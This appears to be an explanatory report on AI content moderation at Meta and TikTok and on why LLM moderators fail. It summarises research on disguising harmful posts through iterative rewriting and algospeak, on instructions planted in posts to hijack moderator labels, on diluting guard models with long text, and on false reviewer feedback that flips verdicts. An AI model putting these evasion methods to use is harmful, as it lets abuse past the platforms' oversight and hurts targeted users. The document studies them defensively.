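With policy-as-prompt, the platform writes its own rules and the model applies them without further training. OpenAI designed its open-weight model gpt-oss-safeguard for this. Neumann and colleagues explain that the developer supplies a written policy, and the model reasons about it before giving a label and an explanation. A general-purpose LLM can also moderate this way with the policy in its system prompt.

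Policy-as-prompt is attractive because platforms can update their rules quickly. If a new slur spreads, a platform that relies on a classifier has to collect examples, label them and retrain the classifier, whereas one that uses policy-as-prompt can add a sentence to its rules. The second platform still has to test the new wording, because an added sentence can change decisions about posts unrelated to the slur.

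The main obstacle to checking every post with an LLM is cost. Using o3 as a chatbot filter costs a cent per check, and at that price checking a billion posts would cost $10 million. Smaller models are much cheaper, but platforms still have reason to reserve LLMs for borderline posts.

### When a model applies rules written for people

Neumann and colleagues argue that moderation depends on more than a policy's text. Human moderators discuss difficult cases, learn how a community uses a word and adjust as its norms change. When an LLM takes over, all of that has to fit into a prompt. A volunteer-run community might reword its rules to suit the model. Some moderators may also keep the prompt secret for fear that users will exploit it, so members would no longer know exactly which rules apply to them.

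Neumann and colleagues also point out that the developer's instructions to a model take priority over the platform's. A platform's seemingly hard rule is therefore one instruction among several, and the model may not follow it consistently. They conclude that LLMs should only assist human decisions, partly because a model can't be held accountable for removing content. Their paper contains no experiment, so it doesn't show how often these problems occur.

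In *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough*, Badhe and Tiwari (2026) asked Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small, fast Google model, to classify 500 posts as hate speech, merely offensive or normal, and gave it the official definitions of those labels. The posts came from HateXplain, a collection of posts from Twitter and the social network Gab that people had already labelled. The model agreed with the human labels 60.2% of the time, compared with about 41% for labelling every post "normal".

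Many of the errors were in posts about minorities. Of the 137 posts that mentioned a protected group but were not hate speech, the model labelled 56 (40.9%) as hate speech. Badhe and Tiwari found that it often mislabelled general insults, African American English and slurs that members of a group use among themselves. The written definition of hate speech requires an attack on a protected group but gives no way to tell an attack from a mention, and the model seems to have relied on associations between words instead.

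Two other models made the same error even more often when given the same definitions. Google's Gemma 4 wrongly labelled 48.9% of the 137 posts as hate speech, and GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu, wrongly labelled 54.7%. A platform's enforcement can therefore change when it switches models, even if its rules stay the same.

Badhe and Tiwari then tried to repair the instructions without changing the policy or the model. A stronger LLM analysed the small model's mistakes on 480 labelled posts and wrote a "playbook" of ten additional rules, each with a note on when it does not apply. The small model checks for exceptions before it checks for violations. For example, the rule about friendly use of a slur comes before the rule that bans it. The small model must also cite the rule it used, which lets the stronger LLM find and rewrite rules that cause new errors.

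With the playbook, accuracy rose to 68.6%, and the share of harmless mentions that the model labelled as hate speech fell to 16.8%. The playbook corrected 79 decisions and introduced 37 new errors, a net gain of 42 correct decisions out of 500. Wrong hate-speech labels fell from nine to none among the 29 posts that mentioned gay people, but only from nine to seven among the 11 that mentioned Jewish people. These samples are too small to establish an error rate for each group, but they show that the average can improve while little changes for one group.

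Older classifiers provide a useful comparison. Researchers often combine precision and recall into one number,

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

and average it over the labels. On this measure the small LLM scored 58.9% with the definitions alone and 68.4% with the playbook. Published scores for BERT, a kind of language model from 2018, are between 67.4% and 68.7% when researchers train it on the full collection. The comparison is rough because the BERT scores come from earlier work, but it suggests that a policy prompt alone can do worse than a much older classifier trained on plenty of examples.

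On a second collection, Social Bias Frames, the model mostly made the opposite error and missed bias that a post implied without stating. A new playbook raised accuracy from 73.1% to 80.0% over 350 posts, but the model also labelled five of 27 harmless mentions as hate speech, up from two. That sample is tiny, but one would expect more of these errors from rules that tell a model to look harder for hidden insults. The trade-off between false positives and false negatives therefore applies to written rules as well as numerical thresholds.

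These results support Neumann and colleagues' claim that the policy text alone is not enough, although they show that more text can fix some of the errors. However, the definitions were much shorter than a large platform's rulebook, and Badhe and Tiwari tested small models that answered without a separate reasoning step. A larger reasoning model might do better, at a higher price. The posts were also ordinary ones, not written to mislead an AI moderator.

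### Meta's move to LLMs

In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that it would deploy more advanced AI systems for enforcement "over the next few years" and rely less on outside contractors. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reports that the new tools run on LLMs and the contractors come from companies such as Accenture. Meta was not changing the rules it enforces.

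In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta promises to compare each system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers and to switch to "AI-first enforcement" only when the system consistently does better than existing methods. People continue to write the policies, make the final decision when someone appeals against losing an account, and decide on reports to the police. Meta also says that the new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before. That figure doesn't measure accuracy, and Neumann and colleagues list weaker performance outside English among the reasons why platforms had not yet widely let LLMs moderate on their own.

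The announcement says AI is better suited than people to repetitive reviews of graphic content and to areas where offenders constantly change their tactics, such as drug sales and scams. Using AI for graphic content spares people from looking at it. Where tactics keep changing, an LLM can apply new instructions everywhere at once, much faster than a platform could retrain thousands of contractors. But the offenders who keep changing tactics also have the most reason to study how the system responds. A single model tends to repeat the same mistakes more than a group of reviewers would, so a disguise that works once may work many times. Tests on past posts can't fully measure this risk, because the people who wrote those posts were trying to get past the old system.

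Three months later, the change seemed to be happening much faster than "the next few years" had suggested. The Financial Times reported in June that LLMs had already taken over about half of Meta's human review requests that year. 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), a Chinese account of the story, adds that the report came from four people with knowledge of Meta's plans, which cover adverts as well as posts and could save the company billions of dollars a year. Human review might fall by more than 90% for some types of content.

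News outlets disagree about what the 90% figure covers. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, applies it to all of Meta's content review and concludes that AI will soon make virtually every decision about posts and adverts. Despite its headline, The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026) limits the figure to specific content formats, as the Chinese account does. The narrower reading is probably right, since two separate accounts include the limit.

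The 50% is a share of human review requests, not all moderation decisions. Meta is rerouting those requests to LLMs, according to MediaPost's *Meta To Use LLMs For Majority Of Content, Ad Review* (2026). Software was already deciding most cases without requesting human review, so LLMs are replacing much of the second check, in which a person could catch the first system's mistake.

How well the new arrangement works is disputed. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* that Meta's own tests favour the AI systems, while employees have complained that the systems wrongly remove posts.

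Meta is also starting to use AI to measure prevalence, its estimate of the share of content views that go to material that breaks its rules. The estimate depends on who labels the sampled content. On Instagram, the measured prevalence of nudity and sexual activity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025, and Meta attributed the apparent increase to better training for its reviewers. Switching from human reviewers to AI could also shift the figures, so a later change in prevalence may not reflect a change in what users see.

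### TikTok's figures

TikTok publishes more detail about its use of automation in the EU because, as Social Media Today explains, the Digital Services Act requires large platforms to report twice a year on their moderation and the staff who do it. Drecksler reports that TikTok had 3,738 human moderators for the EU in the first half of 2026, down 41% from 6,354 in October 2024. With 189 million monthly users there, it had about one moderator for every 50,000 users.

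Most of the cut in moderators came before 2026. TikTok had 64 more moderators in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, and the automated share of removals rose only from 93.8% to 94.1%. From July to December 2025, TikTok removed about 112 million items and reported that its automated decisions were 97.6% accurate, according to Social Media Today. If that accuracy applies to all the automated removals, about 2.5 million of them were wrong.

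TikTok removed 184.0 million videos worldwide in the first quarter of 2026, 178.0 million of them (97%) through automation. IT-Online reports that TikTok reinstated 8.8 million videos after another review. That is equivalent to nearly 5% of removals, but it excludes any wrongful removal that nobody challenged or rechecked.

TikTok's figures can't be compared directly with Meta's 50%. TikTok's percentage covers only removals, so it leaves out posts that moderators reviewed and left up. It also combines all kinds of automation, from file matching to LLMs. Still, software now makes most of TikTok's removals and does a large part of the reviews that people used to do at Meta.

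### A worked example with a billion posts

This hypothetical example shows how a classifier with low error rates performs at this scale. A platform receives a billion posts, of which 0.5% break its rules. Its classifier catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless posts.

Correct flags: 5 million × 0.95 = 4.75 million

Wrong flags: 995 million × 0.01 = 9.95 million

Misses: 5 million × 0.05 = 250,000

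The 0.5% figure is realistic in scale. TikTok's removals in the first quarter of 2026 were about 0.5% of uploads, and Meta put the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook at 0.15–0.16% in late 2025. TikTok's figure counts only what it removed, and Meta's covers one type of content and is based on views, so neither is the true share of posts that break the rules.

Only 32% of the flags are correct, so the platform can't simply remove everything the classifier flags. To match the 97.6% TikTok reported, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one harmless post in 8,500 while still catching 95% of violations. A stricter threshold would reduce wrong flags but miss more violations.

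The platform could instead have people check all 14.7 million flags. At 30 seconds each, that would take about 15,300 eight-hour working days. An LLM that costs a cent per check would do it for $147,000, which helps explain why companies are replacing human reviewers with LLMs. Suppose the LLM confirms 90% of the correct flags and clears 90% of the wrong ones. Wrongful removals fall from 9.95 million to 995,000, but the LLM also clears 475,000 posts that do break the rules, so total misses rise from 250,000 to 725,000.

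Now leave out the LLM and suppose that a tenth of the violators learn to disguise their posts, so that the classifier catches only 20% of them. If everyone posts equally often, the misses become

(4.5 million × 0.05) + (0.5 million × 0.80) = 225,000 + 400,000 = 625,000

| | Nobody adapts | A tenth of violators adapt |
|---|---:|---:|
| Violating posts caught | 4,750,000 | 4,375,000 |
| Violating posts missed | 250,000 | 625,000 |
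| Harmless posts flagged | 9,950,000 | 9,950,000 |

The misses grow two and a half times, even though nine-tenths of the violators have changed nothing. Total flags fall by less than 3%, so a platform that watches only its flag count could easily overlook the change. To notice it, the platform would have to check a random sample of the posts its classifier let through.

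## Why do harmful posts get past AI moderators?

In the worked example, a tenth of violators learned to disguise their posts, and the platform missed two and a half times as many violating posts as before. Disguises work for four main reasons. People understand meanings that models miss, and posters learn from each removal. An AI moderator also reads a post in the same stream of text as its instructions. Finally, the small guard models that do much of the checking may read less, or understand less, than the models they protect.

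### Meanings that people understand and models miss

A disguised post only has to make sense to its intended readers. They often know who is speaking, what came before and what a phrase means in their community, while the moderator may see only the post. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) compare two identical messages that ask a child not to tell their mother about a chat. One comes from an older sibling planning a surprise present, and the other from an adult the child doesn't know. Only the second suggests grooming, and a moderator can't tell them apart from the text alone.

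*An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (Kaushik et al., 2026) found that automated moderation on Roblox, a gaming platform with many child users, often blanked out explicit words but missed harm that developed over several messages. The researchers recorded about two million chat messages from four games in 2024 and 2025, after Roblox's moderation had filtered them. An LLM picked out blocks of conversation that looked unsafe, and the researchers confirmed 322 of the 440 they reviewed. These included grooming, harassment and attempts to move the conversation to another app. In a test sample the LLM found only 71% of the unsafe conversations, so the study doesn't show how common they are.

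*What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* (Yang, Malloy and colleagues, 2026) found that people recognised over 86% of a set of disguised harmful messages, while thirteen moderation systems, some of them commercial, detected fewer than 1%. *Making MLLMs Blind* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports that multimodal models, which process images as well as text, also miss harmful content that people can read.

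Posts that insult a group without using a slur or threat can get past AI moderators even when the poster hasn't tried to disguise them. *Towards Safer AI Moderation* (2025) found that LLM moderators had limited ability to detect nuanced hate speech and implicit racial or gender bias.

### Learning from each removal

When a platform removes a post, the poster learns that the wording failed and can try different wording. Kaushik and colleagues read 12,612 messages from 94 Roblox users whose messages the filter had previously blocked. These users kept refining their wording by altering spellings, using code words and splitting messages over several lines. Because the researchers selected users who had already triggered the filter, the results don't show how many users behave this way.

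People keep finding ways around word bans. *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos* (2026) describes how people who promote eating disorders replace banned terms with new ones, or adopt innocent words that a platform can't block without removing harmless posts.

A disguise can also confuse the people it is meant to reach. Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026), in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, studied this trade-off in algospeak, language that people alter to avoid automated moderation. They disguised 20 false claims about COVID-19 in seven ways and to five degrees, which produced 700 versions. Seven LLMs then judged whether each version was misinformation and, in a separate test, tried to restore the original words. The researchers modelled the results with a logistic curve, which for detection can be written as

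share missed = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(x − x₀)))

where x is the amount of alteration, k sets how steeply the curve rises, and x₀ is the point at which the model misses half the claims.

With GPT-4o-mini, code words were the most effective disguise, but the model could restore a single code word only 40% of the time. Unfamiliar spellings were much easier to restore, and the model still detected over 80% of the most heavily altered claims. There is therefore a trade-off between getting past a moderator and staying readable. However, the study used LLMs in place of human readers, and a community that shares a code word will understand it better than an outsider.

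### Twelve rounds of rewriting

*EvoHarmBench* (Jian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) measured how well AI moderators cope when the disguises on harmful posts keep changing. The researchers, most of them at the Chinese technology company Alibaba, collected 5,002 real posts from Chinese shopping, social media and local-service platforms. Every post had escaped moderation until a user reported it. The posts covered abuse, pornography, gambling and fraud, spam, and adverts that lure people to other services. Professional moderators recorded what each post really meant, and the researchers grouped the posts into 229 clusters by meaning and disguise.

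An LLM then rewrote each cluster over twelve rounds, using the moderator's responses to improve its approach. It could have succeeded trivially by removing the harmful meaning, so each rewrite received two scores. The first, b, was 1 if the moderator let the post through and 0 if it didn't. The second, c, measured how recognisable the harmful meaning still was, from 0 to 1. A rewrite counted as a success only if

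b = 1 and c ≥ 0.5

The table shows the share of posts that got past seven leading LLMs before and after the rewriting, and the final rate for abusive posts alone.

| Moderator | Before rewriting | After twelve rounds | Abusive posts after twelve rounds |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.5 | 31.7% | 73.1% | 46.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.2% | 73.2% | 57.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1% | 73.0% | 48.3% |
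| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 39.5% | 82.8% | 62.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 39.6% | 85.4% | 73.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 41.3% | 86.2% | 71.1% |
| GLM 5.1 | 43.3% | 88.8% | 78.6% |
| Average | 38.4% | 80.3% | 62.5% |

Most of the increase came in the early rounds, so a poster may not need much persistence. Abusive content was the hardest to disguise from these models, while pornography (91.7%) and gambling and fraud (89.8%) were the easiest. Jian and colleagues link this ease to the flexible, coded language people use for those topics.

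Small models did worse. Disguises succeeded against six of them 91.2% of the time on average, and abusive content was no harder to disguise, with a success rate of 95.3%. The researchers had trained three of the six on 5,000 posts from a real platform, half of them harmful, but this helped little against disguises that kept changing. The training lowered the success rate against Qwen3-4B from 92.2% to 89.1%, but the rate rose slightly for Qwen3-8B, from 91.2% to 91.4%, and for DeepSeek-V2-Lite, from 90.6% to 92.5%.

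A disguise developed against one moderator often worked on another. The researchers took 1,000 final rewrites made for each of three leading LLMs and tested them unchanged on the other two. Between 49% and 55% still succeeded, about two-thirds to three-quarters of the original success rate. Someone could therefore practise on a publicly available model before posting to a platform that uses a different one.

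### How far the 80% applies

The 80% figure doesn't measure how many harmful posts get past real platforms. The researchers chose posts that had already evaded moderation, so even the 38.4% before rewriting is higher than one would expect for ordinary harmful posts. They also tested general-purpose LLMs with short written rules instead of the platforms' own systems, which may combine several models with file matching, user reports and human review. The companies have since released newer models.

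The rewriting software also had an advantage over most posters, because the moderator explained each decision. On a real platform, a poster may learn only that the post was removed, and can lose their account after repeated violations.

The success rate depends on the rewriting model as well as the moderator. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, the rewriting model used in the main experiment, succeeded on 73.0% of posts against Gemini 3.1 Pro. Qwen3-32B succeeded on 39.9% and GPT-5.5 on 12.3%. GPT-5.5 failed mostly because it refused, gave warnings or wrote something harmless. Safety training in the rewriting model can therefore help protect a platform too, but posters can choose a model that refuses less.

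People checked 438 rewrites that had passed the moderator. They found that 228 of the 272 the software counted as successes were still harmful (84%), but so were 128 of the 166 it had rejected (77%). Jian and colleagues therefore call their success rates a conservative lower bound, though that isn't certain. If the same proportions held throughout, the true average success rate for the leading LLMs could be from about two-thirds to just over four-fifths, depending on how many rewrites the software had wrongly rejected.

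The benchmark contains no harmless posts, so a moderator could get a perfect score by blocking everything. But rewriting the same posts raised every model's failure rate by at least 35 percentage points under the same moderation rules. Despite the benchmark's limits, this is good evidence that a test on fixed posts can make a moderator look much stronger than it is against someone who adapts.

### Posts that carry instructions

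A poster can also try to control the moderator directly, by planting an indirect prompt injection in the post.

*Confidence scores often separate but do not reliably block prompt-injection hijacks* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on models that sort text into categories, using news articles and film reviews rather than social media posts. A short planted note changed 23% to 65% of the labels that three LLMs gave to news articles, depending on the model and the test. A stronger note changed 99% to 100%. Two specialised models that choose labels but can't write text were harder to mislead. The stronger note changed about three-quarters of one model's labels and 11% to 16% of the other's.

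Sending uncertain decisions to a person can miss many of these errors. Yao and colleagues tested an alarm for low-confidence decisions, set to go off for about 5% of ordinary articles. On the three LLMs, it missed 36% to 73% of the labels changed by the simpler note and 95% to 100% of those changed by the stronger note. A planted instruction can therefore make the moderator assign the wrong label with high confidence, so the post isn't flagged as uncertain and sent to human reviewers.

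Clear rules helped much more. When the researchers marked where the article began and ended and told the model to treat everything inside as data, the stronger note changed only 1% to 3% of labels. But on one LLM, the note still changed 33% of labels when these rules came after the question instead of in the system prompt. The results may not carry over exactly to moderation, where the rules are longer and the categories less distinct than news topics.

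Guard models have the same problem. *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text* (Kanwat, 2026) showed that outsiders can lead them to judge the wrong text.

### Guards that read less

Developers often keep guard models small so that checks are fast and cheap. *Prompt Overflow* (2026) points out that many guards can process only a limited amount of text at once, so a guard may check a long message in pieces while the main model processes it whole.

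AI moderators, or guard models, can miss a harmful passage in a long text even when they receive the whole text. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) placed unsafe passages among neutral text from Wikipedia and tested 13 guard models. On average, the models detected 76% of the unsafe examples when the text was 256 words long, but only 25% at about 32,000 words. Their accuracy on safe texts stayed about the same.

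The researchers then repeated the unsafe passage until it filled the whole text. Detection still fell, but only from 85% to 67.5%. The main problem was therefore dilution, meaning the harmful passage made up a smaller share of what the guard read.

The models' internal workings are consistent with this. An LLM gives each part of its input a weight, called attention, and the weights add up to 1:

attention to harmful passage + attention to neutral text + attention to everything else = 1

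As the neutral text grew, attention to the harmful passage fell to between a third and a fifth of its earlier level in the six guards examined. The gap between the guard's raw scores for its two possible verdicts,

margin = score(unsafe) − score(safe)

shrank at the same time. Once the margin drops below zero, the guard labels the text safe.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard held up best, falling from 84% to 69%, while the 9-billion-parameter ShieldGemma fell from 41% to zero. Most social media posts are far too short for this to be a problem, but it could affect checks on long threads, documents and chatbot conversations.

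### Familiar and unfamiliar attacks

A guard can also miss a harmful request because the request doesn't resemble its training examples. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, November 2025) compared ten openly available guards on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. Many of the new prompts gave a harmful request a plausible professional setting, such as business or research. The table shows the share of prompts that each of five guards judged correctly.

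| Guard model | Familiar prompts | New prompts |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% |

Qwen3Guard scored highest on familiar prompts, but its score also fell the most on new ones. Young suggests that some guards may have trained on the public prompts or very similar ones, but the comparison can't prove it, because the new prompts may be harder.

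The familiar set also included about 500 harmless prompts, while the new set had only ten, so a guard that lets almost everything through will do better on the familiar set. This explains most of LlamaGuard-3-8B's apparent decline. Young's totals imply that it caught about a fifth of the harmful prompts in the familiar set and roughly the same share in the new one. Qwen3Guard's decline was real, from about 90% of the harmful familiar prompts to about a third of the harmful new ones.

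Two guard models sometimes wrote a substantive reply instead of a verdict: Nemotron-Safety-8B in 13.6% of cases and Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B in 11.1%. Some of these replies contained the harmful material the models should have blocked. Young thinks this comes from their earlier training as general-purpose assistants.

The smaller versions of ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 3 were more accurate overall than the larger ones. However, Young wrote the new prompts, all in English, and tested no commercial guards. The prompts were also requests to a chatbot, so the percentages don't measure how often the same models would miss a harmful post.

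### Weaker detection outside English

Sabadin and colleagues tested five open systems, ranging from a simple word list to guard models released in 2025, in eleven languages. They used sentences that native speakers had written or checked. Some expressed hatred without slurs or swear words, and others only resembled hate speech, for example by quoting it to condemn it.

They measured how well each system separated the two groups with the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen hateful sentence gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. For native speakers, who had given only yes-or-no answers, they used balanced accuracy:

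(share of hateful sentences identified + share of harmless sentences accepted) / 2

On both measures, a score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The table compares the three guard models with native speakers in five of the languages.

| Language | Qwen3Guard 0.6B | Qwen3Guard 8B | PolyGuard 7B | Native speakers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| English | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| Spanish | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
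| Mandarin | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Arabic | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.92 |

Across eleven languages, the five systems did reliably worse than native speakers in 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language. The larger Qwen3Guard was much better than the smaller one in nine languages, but only slightly better in Arabic and no better in Hindi. The larger model missed 9% of the implicit hate in English, 63% in Arabic and 77% in Hindi. A better model can therefore raise average performance while widening the gap between languages.

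PolyGuard's developers had trained it in 17 languages, including Arabic and Hindi, so official support for a language doesn't guarantee useful detection. The same caution applies to the language coverage Meta claims for its new moderation systems.

People often write Hindi in Latin letters online, which may explain part of the result for Hindi. The word list contained Hindi terms only in the Devanagari script, so it matched nothing. But a separate toxicity classifier missed only 19% of the implicit hate in the same Hindi sentences, which suggests that the guards' failure is avoidable. That classifier was still poor at telling hateful sentences from harmless ones.

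The researchers have a commercial interest, since two of them founded a company that sells systems for detecting harmful behaviour online and the third advises it. They tested none of its products. The guards they tested were built to check requests to chatbots, not social media posts. Each language had only about 20 sentence patterns for implicit hate, so small differences between languages mean little. The eleven languages don't include any of those with the least training data, for which Sabadin and colleagues expect larger gaps.

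## How can AI moderation harm people who broke no rule?

When an AI moderator flags a harmless post, the author can lose the post or the whole account. Sometimes another person causes the error on purpose by misleading the moderator about what the post means, but many errors involve no attacker. An AI that can change accounts as well as judge posts can cause a different kind of harm, as happened to thousands of Instagram users in spring 2026.

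### False feedback from reviewers

In some moderation systems, an LLM judges a post, a human reviewer agrees or objects, and the LLM then decides again. In *Whitewashing Hate, Smearing Harmless Content*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the reviewer lies. They asked LLMs to label posts as hateful or normal, then sent each model an invented objection that argued for the wrong label.

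Some objections only contradicted the model. Others changed the definition of hateful speech, gave a misleading explanation of the post, or both. The posts came from two existing collections: the Social Bias Inference Corpus, which concerns stereotypes, and the Implicit Hate Corpus, in which much of the hate depends on context. The table shows the share of posts in the first collection that each of four models labelled correctly, before and after the kind of objection that worked best on that model.

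| Model | All posts | Hateful posts | Harmless posts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.1 | 83.9% → 63.4% | 77.7% → 56.1% | 90.1% → 70.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 84.8% → 43.7% | 89.3% → 53.8% | 80.2% → 33.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.9% → 22.3% | 85.2% → 38.1% | 66.6% → 6.4% |
| Gemma4-E4B | 78.3% → 45.1% | 65.0% → 59.8% | 91.5% → 30.3% |

Hateful and harmless posts counted equally in the test, so guessing would score about 50%. Three of the four models ended below that because the objections always pointed to the wrong answer. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 scored almost the same before the objections but were 20 points apart afterward, so ordinary accuracy is a poor guide to how accurate a model stays when a reviewer lies to it. Claude 4.5 started higher than either, at 85.6%, and fell to 37.6%.

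Larger models were no better at resisting the objections. Of three Qwen3.5 models, the one with nine billion parameters was the most accurate before the objections (78.8%) and the least accurate after them (19.6%). The smallest, with two billion, still got 42.6% right afterward, mainly because it labeled nearly every post hateful, including 95% of the harmless ones.

For most models, smearing harmless posts worked better than whitewashing hateful ones. On the Implicit Hate Corpus, objections that combined both tactics cut the four models' accuracy on harmless posts by an average of 69.7% of its starting value, compared with 23.1% for hateful posts. Exceptions included GPT-5.1, which lost slightly more accuracy on hateful posts than on harmless ones in the first collection, and Llama 3.1 8B, which was especially vulnerable to whitewashing and recognised fewer than 3% of hateful posts after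 the more elaborate objections.

When Lu and colleagues followed a false objection with a neutral request to reassess the post, GPT-5.1's accuracy fell by a further 9% to 14%. A second false objection of a different kind also lowered accuracy, so a model that keeps its correct judgment after one false objection may still change it after the next.

A model's willingness to change its answer also lets reviewers correct its mistakes. Honest objections raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the first collection from 75.9% to as much as 97.3%, while false ones lowered it to 22.3%. The model was largely adopting the reviewer's verdict, right or wrong. A platform could tell the model to ignore reviewers, but it would then lose the corrections too.

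An average can hide harm to innocent users, as one attempted remedy shows. The researchers placed a second reviewer's note, which supported the correct label, before the false objection. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the first collection recovered from 22.3% to 53.7%, but nearly all of the gain came from hateful posts. Given two conflicting notes, the model almost always answered "hateful", so it labelled 99.8% of the hateful posts correctly but still only 7.6% of the harmless ones.

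The experiment used only English text, and some of the posts are ambiguous enough that a model could reasonably change its answer. One post labelled hateful only expresses hope that everything goes well at Berkeley that day, and a reader would need to know the occasion to see why anyone objected. But doubtful labels can't explain why Gemini 2.5's accuracy fell by half, since it had labelled most of the same posts correctly a moment earlier.

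### Who could send false feedback?

The attacker in this experiment needs access to the channel that carries reviewers' comments to the model. Most users don't have that access, but a dishonest contractor or volunteer moderator, or someone who has stolen a moderator's login, might.

User reports and appeals could offer a weaker version of this attack. A dishonest report is usually an attempt at smearing, since the reporter wants the post removed, and a dishonest appeal by the post's author is an attempt at whitewashing. Their effect depends on what the platform shows the model. If a report contains only a category from a menu, the reporter cannot add a misleading explanation. If the platform passes on free text, the reporter can argue much as the invented reviewers did, though a model may trust a stranger less than a reviewer. Lu and colleagues did not test reports or appeals, so their success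 rates don't apply to either. But in the role-confusion experiments described earlier, models identified who was speaking partly by style, so a user who writes like a reviewer might gain some of a reviewer's influence.

Appeals can also affect a model through its training. heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* reports that Meta trained its moderation LLMs partly on human reviewers' past decisions in appeals. If people repeatedly misled those reviewers in the same way, the models could learn the error, although an attacker would probably need to influence very many cases.

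Chatbots have a similar weakness. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) showed that an attacker can block legitimate users by making a chatbot's safeguards treat safe requests as harmful.

### Errors without an attacker

The models in the false-feedback study also flagged harmless posts before they received any false feedback. On the Social Bias Inference Corpus, GPT-5.1 labelled 10% of the harmless posts as hateful and Gemini 2.5 labelled 20%. On the Implicit Hate Corpus, GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 23%, Gemini 2.5 flagged 33%, and the much smaller Qwen3-8B flagged 64%.

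These collections contain a much higher share of difficult posts than an ordinary news feed, so a platform that used the same models should see lower error rates. But even a 1% error rate produced more wrong flags than correct ones in the earlier example with a billion posts. The errors also affect people who write about their own religion, race or sexuality more than people who write about football or lunch, because the first group uses words that a moderator associates with hate speech.

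Dialect adds to the risk because a phrase that is friendly in one community can look aggressive to someone from another, and a model trained on that outsider's labels will learn the same reading. Reclaimed words, which are slurs that members of the targeted group now use among themselves, are also easy to misjudge because the same word can be an insult or a greeting depending on who says it. Badhe and Tiwari's tests, described earlier, often produced errors with both dialect and reclaimed words. But their 40.9% error rate covers every harmless mention of a protected group, and neither they nor Lu and colleagues reported separate rates for dialect or reclaimed words.

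Counter-speech, which answers or condemns hate, is easy to misjudge because it often repeats or describes what it opposes. One post in the Implicit Hate Corpus criticised people, "mostly white males", for feeling threatened by having to share with other cultures. Gemma4-E4B correctly accepted it at first, then called it hateful after a false reviewer stretched the definition of hate to include implied stereotypes. But it rejected a false explanation of the post's meaning, because the post plainly criticised exclusion. Since the broad definition caused the error, a platform that wrote an equally broad rule into its policy might get the same wrong result with no attacker involved.

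### Wrongful removals at Meta

Meta employees have described similar errors on a much larger scale. According to Harrison Dupré, they told the *Guardian* in November 2026 that the company's AI systems struggled with nuance, particularly outside English, and removed posts that broke no rule. Some moderation teams had lost as much as half their staff. One employee tried to reach colleagues about a problem and found that their teams no longer existed. Another said that even people who knew someone at Meta now found it much harder to get a complicated case corrected.

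The outside monitoring group Repro Uncensored also recorded a sharp rise in account takedowns on Meta's platforms, from 210 in 2025 to 657 in the first six months of 2026, according to bdnews24.com's *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026). That is about six times as many per month. The count doesn't show how many of those accounts had broken a rule, or whether AI made the decisions. Part of the rise could also come from more people hearing of the group and contacting it.

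Meta denied political bias and disputed that its moderation was failing. It said its latest tests showed that the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people, on average, and found 10% more violations. Meta had given the same two figures months earlier in response to criticism of the rollout, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. The figures may well be accurate, and people do make many moderation errors. The employees could also be right, because results can improve on average and still get worse for some users.

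Suppose human reviewers get 10% of decisions wrong in every language. A reduction of 13% would bring the average down to 8.7%. Now suppose that four-fifths of the decisions concern posts in English, where the AI's error rate is 7.5%, and that its rate in other languages is 13.5%. The average is

(0.8 × 7.5%) + (0.2 × 13.5%) = 6.0% + 2.7% = 8.7%

Meta could then truthfully report 13% fewer mistakes while people who post in other languages suffered 35% more. These rates are invented. Meta's statement gives neither the starting rate nor a breakdown by language, so outsiders can't tell whether anything like this is happening.

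The statement also doesn't separate wrongful removals from missed violations, although the two errors harm different people. Nor does it weigh the consequences, and a hidden comment matters much less than a deleted account that someone used to run a business. The total number of mistakes depends on volume as well. If a cheaper system made 20% more decisions than people used to, with 13% fewer mistakes per decision, the total would change by a factor of

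1.2 × 0.87 ≈ 1.04

and would therefore rise by about 4%.

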